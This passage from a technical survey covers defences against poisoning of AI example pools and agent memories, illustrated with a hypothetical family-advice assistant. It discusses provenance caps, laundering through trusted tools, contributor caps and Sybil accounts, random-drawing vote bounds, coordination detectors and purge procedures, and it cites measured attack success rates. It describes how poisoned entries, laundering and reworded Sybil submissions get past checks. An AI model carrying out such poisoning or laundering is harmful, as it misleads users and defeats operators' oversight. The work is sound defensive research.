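Here *provenance* is a trust level for the channel and *content* is a score for how confident the wording is. Hesitant wording can lower the reliability of an observation from a trusted channel, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's trust level. Singh added this cap because confident wording is easy to fake. False statements like "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" got an average content score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hesitant ones. Singh wrote both the statements and the scoring system, so the result shows that such scores can be fooled but doesn't measure how often this would happen in a deployed system.

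In a simulation, four trusted observations established the true answer, and an attacker then added false ones through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. Fifty false observations did not change the answer in any of 400 trials. A simple majority count still returned the true answer after three false observations but not after ten, and a memory that kept only the latest value returned a false answer after one.

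The arithmetic explains this result. If there are two possible answers, an observation in favour of one of them multiplies its odds by

$$\frac{r}{1-r}$$

At a reliability of 0.2 this factor is 0.25, so each false observation makes the false answer less likely. At 0.5 the factor is 1, and repeating an observation has no effect. This matches Singh's finding that the defence held at trust levels up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. With more possible answers, the same rule divides the remaining probability among them, which lowers the highest safe reliability. With ten possible answers it would be 0.1, so enough false observations at 0.2 would eventually make the false answer the most likely one.

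The cap also weakens true corrections from a low-trust channel. When Singh sent correct information through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, accuracy averaged 54% with the cap, compared with 100% without it. With the cap, accuracy was 88% where conflicting statements were rare and 21% where there was a lot of false information to overcome.

Singh assumed all of these trust levels. The simulation shows what happens if a system is told in advance which channels to distrust, but does not test whether the system could identify them itself.

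The cap helps most when poison and legitimate information arrive through different channels. In the advice assistant, everyone uses the same web form, so honest and dishonest contributors would have the same cap. The operator could give established accounts a higher cap, but a newcomer, who would have the lower one, may be the only person with experience of an unusual problem.

### Laundering

A cap based on origin fails if untrusted content can acquire a trusted origin, which is known as laundering. Singh passed the same poison through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data. The attack's success rate returned to 100% when the system gave the result the tool's own trust level, but fell back to 0% when the result kept the low trust level of its original source. Making a label follow content through every step is called taint tracking. Singh measured what it would achieve but did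 not build it, and regards it as the difficult part of the defence.

An operator of a human-written bank can accidentally give untrusted content a trusted provenance record. Suppose a model merges ten submissions about family loans into one entry, which the software stores under the operator's name. If three of the ten promoted a loan company, the merged entry may promote it too, but it is now recorded as coming from the most trusted source in the pool.

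Louck's *origin-bound authority* and Xu and colleagues' *non-amplification firewall* are both systems for preventing laundering in agents. They keep trust labels where the model can't edit them and check the labels when the agent is about to do something consequential, such as making a payment. They differ mainly in how they handle mixed sources and in how untrusted content can gain authority.

| | Origin-bound authority | Non-amplification firewall |
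|---|---|---|
| Starting label | from the channel | from the channel |
| Summary of mixed sources | the whole item gets the label of its least trusted source | each claim gets the label of its own least trusted source |
| Output of a trusted tool that read untrusted data | untrusted | untrusted |
| Way to gain authority | two independent trusted parties, or the user's approval of that exact action | the user's recorded confirmation of the same target and type of action |

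Louck tested eight models from six companies. Without a defence, the attacker's action went ahead in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that used laundering. A defence that followed links between entries stopped the direct attacks but allowed 47% of the laundered ones, because the agent's own summaries broke the links. Origin-bound authority stopped all 192 direct attacks and all 192 attempts at each of three kinds of laundering. It also allowed every legitimate action that two trusted parties had confirmed. A program checked the rule in all 3,270 reachable states of a small formal model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found no violation.

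Requiring two parties helps only to the extent that they are independent. In a further test with three models, Louck gave the attacker control of trusted parties. Control of one party allowed no attacks, while control of two independent parties allowed 67%. Control of two parties that shared an administrator also allowed 67% if the system counted them separately, but none if it counted them as one. For the advice assistant, this suggests that two moderators who rely on the same website or report to the same manager should not always count as two approvals.

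Xu and colleagues show why content needs a source label before a model rewrites it. In one set of 30 attacks, with memories written by a small model, 86.7% succeeded. A filter that searched the finished summaries for signs of their source left this rate unchanged, because the summaries no longer mentioned the source. Asking the model to write the source into each summary didn't help either, and 96.7% of attacks succeeded when nothing enforced the labels. The full system recorded the source separately and checked it before each action. It stopped all 30 attacks and allowed all 12 actions that users had confirmed.

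Both systems depend on correct labels. The system treats missing provenance data as untrusted, so when Xu and colleagues removed 20% of that data, no attacks succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went ahead. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

Both systems control actions, not answers, which is a more basic limitation for the advice assistant. Louck reports that untrusted memories still biased answers at a high rate under every defence tested, including origin-bound authority. An agent that can't send a payment to the attacker is much safer, even if it still mentions the attacker's company. The advice assistant only produces answers, so it would get almost none of this benefit.

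The operator could adapt the idea by treating inclusion in a prompt as the action that needs authority. This would create a verified pool, where untrusted submissions and anything derived from them stay out of prompts until trusted people approve them.

### Verified queries in database products

Some of the clearest examples of verified pools are in products that let people query a company's database in ordinary language. A model translates each question into SQL, the standard database query language, using approved pairs of questions and queries as examples.

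Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* describes a verified pool. When a user's question resembles one in the repository, the software uses the matching verified query to write a new query, and identifies the verified query in its response. To add an entry through Snowflake's own app, a person asks a question, inspects the generated query and its results, corrects the query if necessary, and saves it as verified. One person can do all of this without a second reviewer.

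Each entry has a name, a question and a query, plus optional fields for who verified it and when. These fields are ordinary text, so anyone who can edit the file can enter any name. Their reliability as a provenance record depends on how well the company controls who can edit the file.

In Genie, a similar product from Databricks, approval also depends on editing rights. According to Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent*, the software finds popular queries that colleagues have run on the same data and suggests them as examples. Anyone with permission to edit the agent and view the query can accept or reject a suggestion. Databricks explains elsewhere that editors can also correct a query the model wrote and save it to guide later answers.

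Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* reserves the term "trusted assets" for functions and adjustable example queries whose exact logic an agent author has verified. Genie marks an answer as "Trusted" when it uses one of these queries, according to Microsoft's *Add SQL examples and instructions to a Genie Space*. Google has renamed its equivalent entries from "golden queries" to "verified queries", according to Google Cloud's *Conversational analytics in BigQuery*.

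Only certain employees can approve entries in these closed pools, but other people's behaviour still affects what the approvers consider. Snowflake's *Verified query suggestions (Preview)* (2025) announced a feature that monitors incoming requests for possible additions. A user who repeatedly asked a misleading question might therefore get a bad query recommended to an approver. If the approver took the recommendation as evidence of quality, the query would gain unearned credibility.

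Approval can also involve less checking than the word suggests. Snowflake's *Semantic View Autopilot* takes user-supplied example queries and adds the valid ones as verified queries. If "valid" means only that a query runs correctly on the tables, the "verified" label doesn't show that anyone checked whether the query answers the question.

Still, SQL is easier to check than advice, because the approver can run the query and compare the result with a figure they know. Approving the loan-company entry makes a named person accountable for judging the advice sound, but that judgement could still be wrong.

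### How approval lapses

Snowflake's listed fields do not include an expiry date, so an approved query apparently stays in use until someone edits or removes it. If nobody filled in the optional approval date, a later editor can't tell how old the approval is. Databricks lets an administrator mark a whole agent as "Certified" or "Deprecated", but not individual examples.

An approved query can become wrong without anyone changing it. Suppose a company decides that sales in California should include online orders delivered there. The old query will still run and produce a plausible figure, so people may not notice the error.

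In Genie, a reviewer can't change the SQL of a suggested query before accepting it, but editors can change both the question and the SQL afterwards. If approval is tied to an entry's name instead of its exact text, someone can have a harmless version approved and then alter it. If the software stored a hash of the approved version, it could suspend the entry as soon as the text no longer matched.

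Operators can retest approved entries, but some tests can't detect errors in them. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst evaluations* describes a test that uses verified queries as the expected answers. This can show whether the system still agrees with its approved examples, but a wrong example would go undetected because the same query is also the expected answer. Databricks keeps its test questions separate from the material that guides the model, so a mistake in an example may show up as a wrong answer, unless the same person made the same mistake in both places.

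For the advice assistant, an approval could expire on a fixed date, after any edit, or when the operator adopts a new model that may respond differently to the same examples. Frequent renewal takes a lot of reviewers' time. If two people each spent ten minutes on every entry, approving a pool of 1,000 would take about 333 hours of work, and with annual expiry they would have to repeat it every year.

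### What a closed pool loses

The work of approving examples limits how much a verified pool can cover. Snowflake warns that if the system learns only to match approved questions, the benefit soon levels off, because each new type of question needs another approved query. It suggests moving the knowledge in those queries into general definitions that apply to many questions. Family advice has no obvious equivalent, since a general rule about lending to relatives would leave out the details that make an example useful.

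When a user's question has no close match in the verified pool, the operator can let the model answer without examples or fall back on unverified entries. Falling back provides examples for more questions, but an attacker could exploit it by planting entries on topics the approvers haven't reached, since those are the topics where the model would use unverified entries.

A small pool also gives each approved entry more influence. Suppose approvers admit four honest entries on lending to relatives and, by mistake, the loan-company entry. With five examples per prompt, the poisoned entry would appear in every prompt on the topic. In an open pool with 20 honest entries and the same poisoned one, all equally likely to be matched, the poisoned entry would appear in about 24% of those prompts.

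The closed pool can still be safer because the approvers stopped the attacker's other entries. In the earlier invented example, one slanted entry among five rarely changed the answer, but three almost always did. The closed pool therefore keeps this advantage only if the approvers' mistakes are occasional and isolated.

The loss of diversity is harder to measure. Operators use some pools to steer a model towards the values of particular groups, and people outside those groups may be poor judges of what belongs. In Mahbub and colleagues' tests, a few real answers from Nigeria helped far more than answers the model had inferred. A pool that depended on staff in one country could easily omit the few entries that would help most.

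Honest approvers can also slant a pool without approving anything false. Pan and colleagues changed an agent's behaviour just by choosing which of its authentic experiences to keep, and approvers make the same kind of choice. If all the approvers believe that families should keep money matters formal, they may judge sincere advice to give the brother the money unwise and reject it. The remaining entries would then agree with one another, which may make them steer the model more strongly.

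The operator can accept submissions from anyone and still serve only those that pass approval, with approvers from several of the groups that use the service. They could approve an entry as a sincere and harmless example of one view without agreeing with it. They should also record why they reject entries, so that someone can later check whether the rejections fall mainly on one group or point of view.

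## Caps on contributors and limits on their influence

A contributor cap limits how many entries from one contributor the pool stores, retrieves together or counts in a decision. The cap applies whatever the entries recommend, so unlike review and approval, it doesn't depend on someone's judgement of an entry. This is useful because slanted advice can get past careful reviewers. However, the operator has to be able to tell contributors apart, and the cap restricts honest contributors as well as attackers.

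### What a cap can count

A cap on submissions per period slows an attacker. If the advice assistant accepts one entry per account per week, someone with ten entries promoting a loan company needs ten weeks to submit them. That gives other people time to write competing entries and reviewers time to notice the pattern, but all ten entries can still end up in the pool.

A cap on stored entries limits how many entries one account can have in the pool. A cap on entries per prompt applies at retrieval, when the software goes down its ranked list and skips any entry from an account that already has one in the prompt. A cap on votes limits how much one account can contribute to getting an entry approved.

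A storage cap restricts an account less than its share of the pool suggests. An account with three entries holds only 0.3% of a pool of 1,000, but all three can be on the same topic. The table shows the share of answers on the topic that give the planted advice when an attacker has one account and ten entries ready. It uses the earlier invented odds for slanted advice.

| Limit on the account | 20 honest entries on the topic | 2 honest entries on the topic |
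|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | over 99% |
| Three stored entries | 8% | 99% |
| One entry per prompt | 2% | 18% |

The storage cap helps a lot on the well-covered topic but does almost nothing on the thinly covered one, because three poisoned entries and two honest ones exactly fill a five-example prompt. The per-prompt cap still helps on the thinly covered topic because it leaves only one poisoned example beside the two honest ones. The software fills the other two places with examples from neighbouring topics, which are assumed in the table to have no effect on the answer.

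### Drawing the examples at random

The per-prompt cap can still leave one poisoned example in every prompt on a topic. SMSR, whose signing component Sharma tested on a company assistant, has a second component for poison that arrives through a legitimate account. This component limits the effect of a few poisoned entries even if the software can't identify them.

The software retrieves *m* candidates, more than it intends to show. It then builds *n* separate prompts, each with *k* examples drawn at random from the candidates, and gets an answer to each. Finally, it takes a vote among the answers. If *t* of the candidates are poisoned, the probability that a prompt contains none of them is

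$$p_{\text{clean}}=\frac{\binom{m-t}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

With 20 candidates, five examples per prompt and one poisoned entry, this is 75%. The attacker needs false answers from at least half of the prompts. In the worst case, every prompt that contains poison produces a false answer, so the attack succeeds with a probability of at most

$$\delta=\sum_{i=\lceil n/2\rceil}^{n}\binom{n}{i}(1-p_{\text{clean}})^{i}\,p_{\text{clean}}^{\,n-i}$$

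With five prompts, each having a 25% chance of containing the poisoned entry, the probability that three or more contain it is 10.4%. Here are the bounds for other cases, with the success rates that Sharma measured over 450 trials each:

| Candidates | Poisoned | Prompts containing poison | Bound on attack success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 25% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 45% | 40.2% | not tested |
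| 20 | 3 | 60% | 68.4% | not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 45% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 68% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 80% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

Without this component, nearly every such attack succeeded. When the agent wrote the poison itself, random drawing cut the attack's success from 65.3% to 5.3%. Random drawing helps by making rank matter less. An entry that closely paraphrases a common question takes the top place in every prompt under ordinary retrieval, but with random drawing, once it is among the candidates, it has the same chance as the entry ranked twentieth.

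The bound rises quickly with *t*, so it is useful only if something keeps *t* small. Sharma suggests that per-user write quotas could do this but does not test any. Capping each account's entries among the 20 candidates would set a maximum for *t* for any given number of colluding accounts, although this is an inference from the formula that no experiment has checked. If each account can have only one entry, *t* can't exceed the number of colluding accounts, and the bound is 10.4% against one account, 40.2% against two and 68.4% against three. If each account can have three entries, the bound rises to 68.4% against one account and 98.2% against two.

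Drawing from more candidates lowers the bound. Sharma calculates that keeping it at or below 10% takes 21 candidates for one poisoned entry, 39 for two and 57 for three. But the advice assistant has only 20 honest entries on lending to relatives, so most of the 57 would be off topic. If only two of 20 candidates were honest entries on the topic, more than half of the prompts would contain neither. The attack would usually fail, but users would also get little benefit from the pool.

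Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. Sharma ran 80 such trials across four set-ups, so if they were evenly divided, the drop is one question out of 20. Each user query also takes ten model calls instead of one, five to answer and five to judge the answers.

### What the vote needs to know

The judge is a model that labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the software counts the labels. Every test scenario specified the correct answer and the one the attacker wanted, but a deployed assistant would have neither. If the operator had a list of correct answers, the assistant could use it directly, and operators usually learn what an attacker wanted only after finding the attack. Two Claude models agreed on 97.6% of 84 labels, so the labelling was consistent, but this doesn't show how well a judge would do without those two answers.

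The three labels also leave a small gap in the guarantee, because the software returns an answer with the most frequent label, whereas the proof covers only an outright majority. Five prompts could produce two malicious answers, one correct answer and two that are neither. If the software broke that tie in the attacker's favour, two contaminated prompts would be enough, and the bound for one poisoned entry would be about 37% instead of 10.4%. The measured 8.0% suggests that this seldom happened. An operator could close the gap by returning an answer only when at least three prompts support it.

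Counting identical answers removes the need for a judge but works very badly. Suppose two of the five prompts contain poison and both produce "The limit is $50,000", while the three clean prompts produce differently worded admissions that the assistant doesn't know. No two of the admissions match, so the false answer wins by two votes to one. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect. On one set of responses to 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded in 93.3% of scenarios when identical text was counted and in 13.3% when the judge's labels decided. The 13.3% was low by chance, as the rate with the judge was 37.8% over 30 repetitions.

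Grouping answers by meaning would solve this for expense limits, where there is one right answer, but it might not for family advice. Three clean prompts could produce three different recommendations, to lend the brother money, give it to him, or refuse, while the two poisoned prompts both produce answers naming the loan company. The minority would win again, this time because the clean answers differ in meaning.

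Voting on a narrower question, such as whether an answer recommends a named company, could avoid this. The vote would have only two outcomes, so disagreement about the brother couldn't split it, and the software could remove any company that fewer than three of the five answers mention. But the operator has to think of the question beforehand, so a general slant towards formal contracts would still get through.

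### Defences that rely on agreement

A-MemGuard, a defence for agent memories, also checks for agreement. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), it compares the reasoning that each retrieved memory leads to and filters out memories whose reasoning deviates from the consensus. It then stores the detected failures as lessons for later tasks.

Sharma compared SMSR with a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which answered each question with and without the memory and used the answer without it whenever the two differed. With 20 legitimate entries and one poisoned one, the attack succeeded in 3.8% of 450 trials against simplified A-MemGuard, compared with 8.0% against SMSR. Sharma calls the two defenses comparable because their confidence intervals overlap, but the overlap is slight, and simplified A-MemGuard was probably better at stopping this attack, though it comes with no guarantee.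 Its task was also easy, because the policies belonged to an invented company. The model could not have known them, so the check always flagged the poisoned answer. It might well have flagged true policies too, and Sharma doesn't report its accuracy on ordinary questions. In the advice assistant, ignoring the pool whenever it changes the answer would defeat the purpose of having a pool.

Other tests of A-MemGuard have been less favourable. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, ran it against planted memories designed to make an agent leak data. With similarity retrieval, the attack's success rate fell only from 80% to 70% on Kimi-K2.5 and rose from 20% to 25% on GPT-5.4. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, used its consistency check to decide which claims a team of agents could share. It rejected between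 0% and 18% of the false claims, depending on the model, because they came with source text that supported them.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard copes with a few injected entries but fails when an attacker floods the store until the forged entries form the consensus. When Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard for their benchmark, they had to skip the consensus check whenever only one record was retrieved, because there was nothing to compare it with. A topic with few entries in the advice bank could have either problem.

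RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG apply similar ideas to retrieved documents, which supply facts instead of showing a model how to answer. RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each isolated piece of evidence and combines the answers. ReliabilityRAG identifies which sources contradict one another and selects a consistent set. Both have guarantees that hold when poisoning stays within certain limits. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027) tested what happens when several poisoned passages reach the same prompt. For each question, the researchers wrote three false passages supporting the same wrong answer and showed the model five passages.

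The two defences gave identical results in this short-answer test, though they might not in others. The attack succeeded 22.8% of the time with one poisoned passage in the prompt, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Over all the exposed questions, the defences lowered attack success only from 57.6% to 51.2%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 21.6%. These results don't contradict the defences' guarantees, but they show that a vote helps little once the attacker supplies much of the evidence. A cap on each contributor's share of the prompt would address that directly, as long as the three passages come from one contributor.

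### Many accounts, one attacker

Caps on contributors often fail because one party can run many accounts, called **Sybil accounts**, to get around per-account limits. If an attacker uses ten accounts with one entry each, a cap of one entry per account in each prompt has no effect, and the attacker is back to 41% on the topic with 20 honest entries.

No published experiment appears to have tested a contributor cap on a demonstration pool directly. Jiang and colleagues' work on votes is the closest. Their shared agent memory accepts one endorsement per identity for each entry, and an entry with *N* endorsements becomes available to everyone without further checks. If an honest reviewer catches a poisoned entry with probability *q* and the attacker controls *f* identities, the entry can collect its endorsements without an objection only if *N* − *f* honest reviewers all miss the poison. The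 chance of this is at most

$$(1-q)^{N-f}$$

Suppose an entry needs ten endorsements and honest reviewers catch poison 60% of the time. If an attacker controls five identities, a poisoned entry has at most about a 1% chance of getting the endorsements it needs. With eight identities the limit is 16%, and with ten the attacker needs no honest reviewer. The full bound also includes a second route, in which an objection sends the entry to a panel of up to 31 reviewers and 20 acceptances clear it.

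Jiang and colleagues checked their analysis with five billion simulated attempts to get poison approved, using reviewers whose accuracy they had set in advance. In a simulated community of 120 users, raising the number of endorsements from 3 to 14 made the bound 58 times smaller and added only 0.64 approvals per user on average. Beyond some point, more endorsements stopped helping because the panel could still make mistakes. The risk also rose when reviewers made the same mistakes.

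Researchers submitted 12 entries containing direct injection attacks to live communities of up to 90 AI agents, and none received enough endorsements. This is encouraging, but if each entry had a 22% chance of approval, all 12 would fail about one time in 20. A direct injection is also easier to recognise than a slanted recommendation, and the limit applied to votes on an entry, not to how many entries one party could add. A proper test of a contributor cap would give the same attacker one, three and ten accounts, vary the cap, and record the answers on each topic and the good entries the cap excluded.

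These analyses assume the number of hostile identities, which is reasonable only if the operator makes accounts costly to obtain.

Identity checks are the most direct way to make it harder for one person to open many accounts, since each account requires a separate document or phone number. But they also deter people who would share a story about family debt only if they could stay anonymous, and they don't stop an attacker from paying real people to submit entries.

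A waiting period forces the attacker to plan ahead. If an account has to be three months old before its entries can reach a prompt, the attacker can't react quickly to a newly popular topic. But the attacker can age a hundred accounts in the same three months as one.

Johnson's protocol limits each new account's influence by giving its vote the minimum weight, and it also sets a maximum weight for any vote. If a new account's vote had a fifth of the weight of an established account's, an attacker would need 15 new accounts to match three established ones. Lower weights increase the number of accounts an attacker needs, but they don't cap the total influence of those accounts. Johnson leaves a full analysis of such attacks to later work.

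If the software treated all new accounts as one contributor and allowed that group one entry among the 20 candidates, *t* would be at most 1 however many new accounts the attacker opened, and SMSR's bound would stay at 10.4%, unless older accounts joined the attack. However, honest newcomers would have to compete with every fake account for that single place. Singh's cap on low-trust channels has a similar drawback, as it made true corrections from those channels much less effective. An operator could apply the one-entry rule only to topics where new accounts suddenly become active.

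### Looking for coordinated entries

An operator who can't link the accounts may still be able to link their entries. The simplest method is to search for copies, but an attacker can defeat it by rewording them.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested sybil poisoning of document retrieval, using passages rather than accounts as the sybils. For each question, they wrote six passages supporting the same false answer, either as near-copies or in clearly different words. A filter that flagged passages sharing at least 60% of their words caught every group of near-copies and none of the reworded groups.

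Rewording also made the attack more effective. In one test on 500 questions, each prompt contained the six poisoned passages, two that supported the right answer and two fillers. Qwen2.5-72B gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time with near-copies and 22.8% with reworded passages. With near-copies, the model was still right only 16.4% of the time, but it mostly declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer. Lee and Kim attribute the difference to varied passages looking like independent evidence. The result comes from one model and prompts that contained mostly poisoned passages, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

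A filter based on vectors can recognise rewording, but honest entries on one topic also resemble each other:

| Similarity needed to flag | Reworded groups caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The 20 honest entries on lending to relatives make 190 pairs. If the same rates held, the filter would flag about three of these pairs at the middle setting and 23 at the strictest.

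Li, Guo and Xu's detector, CoordGuard, scores each pair of passages retrieved for a query by multiplying their similarity to each other by the lower of their two similarities to the query. It then links the pairs whose scores stand out and removes the highest-scoring linked group from the prompt. CoordGuard doesn't check which answer is true, so it doesn't need the knowledge that SMSR's judge needs.

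On the same questions as before, the defense cut attack success from 57.6% to 16.7%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. This loss is unsurprising because the defense removed passages from 90% of clean prompts, on average about half of the five. A milder version acts only when a group's score is unusually high compared with scores on clean prompts. It kept accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks succeed.

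In a controlled comparison, CoordGuard did worst against a single poisoned passage, which forms no group. The attack succeeded 21.3% of the time with one passage, 6.7% with two, and 8.1% with three. A per-prompt cap would in principle complement CoordGuard, because an attacker with one account would get only one entry, and an attacker with several accounts would have to coordinate them.

The detector may not transfer well to a bank of advice. Of the clean questions on which it lowered accuracy, 80% depended on a single source of evidence, and the group of passages it removed came from that source. In a demonstration pool, the tightest group could often be the best examples. It would be safer to use the score to choose which entries a person should review together, along with the dates the contributors' accounts were opened.

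Even perfect detection of copying would not keep out all false claims, because independent sources can be wrong in the same way. Li, Wang and colleagues gave one admission rule the true record of which sources copied which. The rule rejected every copied claim, whether true or false, but when the second source was independent, it admitted 95% of false claims and 90% of true ones.

### Prolific experts and minority views

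A cap on entries per contributor often affects the most useful contributors first. Suppose a debt counsellor wrote 20 of the 30 honest entries on lending to relatives, ten other people wrote one each, and an attacker has three entries in the pool. About 40% of prompts on the topic contain at least one of the attacker's entries. If the operator limits every account to three stored entries, the pool loses 17 of the counsellor's entries and none of the attacker's, and the share of poisoned prompts rises to 71%.

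The same cap helps only a little against an attacker with ten entries. It lowers the share of prompts with any poisoned examples from 78% to 71%, and the share with three or more from 9% to 2%.

A per-prompt cap restricts the counsellor less than a storage limit does. All 20 entries stay in the pool and can be retrieved, but only one at a time, so a user may miss the second-best match. The operator could raise the storage limit for people with a good record and keep the per-prompt cap for everyone. Exempting experts from both limits would make their accounts the most valuable ones to steal.

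Vote caps and independence rules are harder on minority views. An entry that needs ten endorsements may never get them if few of the people who see it share the tradition it comes from. Independence rules can also reject most plain facts. In Li, Wang and colleagues' tests, a rule that required two independent sources admitted a smaller share of true claims than of false ones with all four models. The shares ranged from 5% to 13% for true claims and from 12% to 31% for false ones. Many true claims had only one source, or a second one that the rule counted as a copy.

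Per-prompt caps can help or hurt a minority. In Mahbub and colleagues' tests, four real answers from Nigeria greatly improved the predictions, but if one person had contributed all four, a cap of one example per contributor in each prompt would have let only one through. If one person who favors formal contracts wrote most of the entries on family loans, the same cap would make room for entries from people who would give a brother the money without a contract.

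## Purging poisoned examples and checking that they are gone

Some poisoned examples will get past reviews, provenance checks and caps, so an operator also needs a way to purge them once they are discovered. A purge removes the poisoned entries and anything made from them. Deleting one known entry is quick, but it is harder to find the related entries, spare the good ones around them, and confirm that the assistant's answers have changed.

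### From a complaint to a repaired pool

Suppose a user complains that the advice assistant promoted a loan company when asked about lending money to a brother, and a moderator finds that other users got similar answers.

The operator first freezes writes to the searchable pool. New submissions can wait in quarantine, and the assistant can answer questions on the topic without examples. The operator also saves a snapshot of the pool, because deleting entries immediately would destroy evidence of where they came from. Freezing is more urgent for an agent memory, since the agent can copy poisoned examples into new entries while the operator is still searching for them.

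The prompt log lists the five examples used to produce the bad answer. Once the operator knows that one of them is poisoned, they search for other entries that came from the same account or session, arrived in the same week, name the same company, or use similar wording. They also check which other entries the account voted for.

The operator then removes these entries and their copies. If a model merged several submissions into one entry, rebuilding that entry from the honest submissions is safer than editing it. The operator also clears saved answers, since many services store answers to common questions to avoid calling the model again, and a stored answer would keep recommending the company after its source was gone. The operator then rebuilds the search index, which may still hold the deleted entries' vectors. Finally, the operator reruns the queries that went wrong and lifts the freeze.

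A deletion command can fail silently. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for commands to agent memories and tests it on five storage systems. One of them, Cognee, doesn't expose the identifiers that its deletion command needs, so a request to delete a particular record does nothing. In three of the five, a command to expire old records matches every record if the operator omits the condition. Counting the entries before and after a purge would catch both problems.

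### Tracing an answer to its examples

The log doesn't show which of the five examples mattered. The simplest test is to remove one example, rerun the query and compare the answers. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, define the influence of example *i* as

$$\Delta_i=d(r,r_{-i})$$

Here *r* is the response to the full prompt, *r*₋ᵢ is the response without example *i*, and *d* measures how much further *r*₋ᵢ is from the answer the attacker wanted than *r* is.

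This works well when a single entry causes the harm, but it can fail when several entries support each other. The table applies the earlier invented odds of slanted advice to a prompt with three poisoned and two honest examples.

| Examples removed from the prompt | Chance of the planted advice |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| One honest | over 99% |
| One poisoned | 82% |
| Two poisoned | 18% |
| Three poisoned | 1% |

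The assistant will probably still recommend the company whichever single example the operator removes. Someone who reran the query once per example, leaving out a different one each time, could easily conclude that all three poisoned entries are harmless.

Gao and colleagues therefore also remove examples in pairs and calculate an interaction:

$$\Omega_{ij}=\Delta_i+\Delta_j-d(r,r_{-ij})$$

In their attacks that split the poison across several records, the model needed all the pieces, so removing either of two had much of the same effect as removing both. The interaction was positive, averaging 0.18. For two of the loan-company entries, it would be about −0.46 if the score is the probability that the model gives the planted advice, because each entry can substitute for the other. An operator trying to detect coordinated submissions should therefore also look for strongly negative values.

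Five examples form ten pairs, and there are 31 ways to remove one or more of them, so an operator can try every combination several times. That isn't possible with the 50 retrieved texts per question that *TracLLM* (2025) used in some of its tests. Several methods estimate influence with less computation. LIME and its extension ContextCite, both discussed in *TracLLM*, vary the input many times and fit a simple model that predicts how the output changes. *AttnTrace* (2025) instead uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each part of its prompt as it writes. This requires access to the model's internal values, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide.

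All of these methods examine one prompt, and the attacker may have other entries in the pool that are not in that prompt. Suppose the operator finds and deletes three of the attacker's ten entries on family loans. The other seven remain in the pool with 20 honest entries, and 81% of prompts on the topic would still contain at least one poisoned entry, down from 89%.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, a system for tracing poisoned documents. It retrieves the texts closest to the failed query, identifies those responsible for the wrong output, and repeats the search until no poisoned texts remain among the top results. Someone must first notice the wrong answer and give it to the system. A later system, TRACE, works out the attacker's intended answer from the documents. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via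 Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports that TRACE detected poison better than RAGForensics and took less time per question.

These systems search for a specific false answer. The loan company's name would probably serve as one, but a general slant towards formal contracts gives them no specific answer to search for. An entry written in good faith that leads the assistant to suggest a credit union could also score as highly as a planted one, so high influence doesn't prove bad intent.

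### What happens when the right records go

Gao and colleagues also measured how far behaviour recovers when tracing is perfect. They ran their benchmark of 1,227 cases on ten models with three memory designs. The poison was a single harmful record, several records that looked harmless separately, or a dormant record that mattered only under some later condition, such as writing an end-of-month report.

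One experiment removed the poisoned records from the prompt and left everything else in place. Another deleted them from the store and reran the search, so that other records could take their place. A response counted as "recovered" if it had matched the attacker's answer before the removal and matched the correct answer afterward.

| Poison | Poisoned responses, before | Poisoned responses, removed from prompt | Recovered, removed from prompt | Recovered, deleted and searched again |
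|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single record | 37.4% | 1.1% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| Several records | 86.2% | 1.8% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Dormant record | 53.9% | 3.0% | 92.2% | 93.1% |

This is good evidence that the effects of poison in a prompt are largely reversible, and the replacement records did not bring the problem back. But the researchers had planted the poison themselves, so they knew exactly which records to delete. An operator who misses some should expect a lower recovery rate, depending on how many remain on the topic.

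### Choosing what to delete

PurgeBench, which Munirathinam built alongside memorywire, tests procedures that have to find the poison. It adds 30 poisoned entries to an agent's memory, applies a procedure, and calculates

$$\text{score}=\frac{2EU}{E+U}\times R$$

*E* is the share of poison eradicated, *U* is the useful memory retained, and *R* is resistance to the poison's re-emergence. The fraction is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*, which is zero if either is zero. Doing nothing and wiping the whole store therefore both score zero.

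The poisoned entries fall into five classes. *Direct* entries state the attacker's claim openly, *laundered* ones have passed through something trusted, and *dormant* ones stay inactive until a later occasion. *Procedural* entries concern how to carry out a task, and *entangled* ones embed an instruction in a legitimate memory from a trusted source.

In Munirathinam's tests of seven procedures, deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. It eradicated every class except the entangled one. If the classes were the same size, removing four of the five would give an *E* of 0.8, and perfect marks on the other two measures would bring the score to 0.89. The lower actual score would then mean that the procedure lost some useful memory, let some poison re-emerge, or both. A set of detectors that examine only content scored 0.036. They look for signs of injected instructions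 and leaked secrets, but the poison consisted of plausible false statements.

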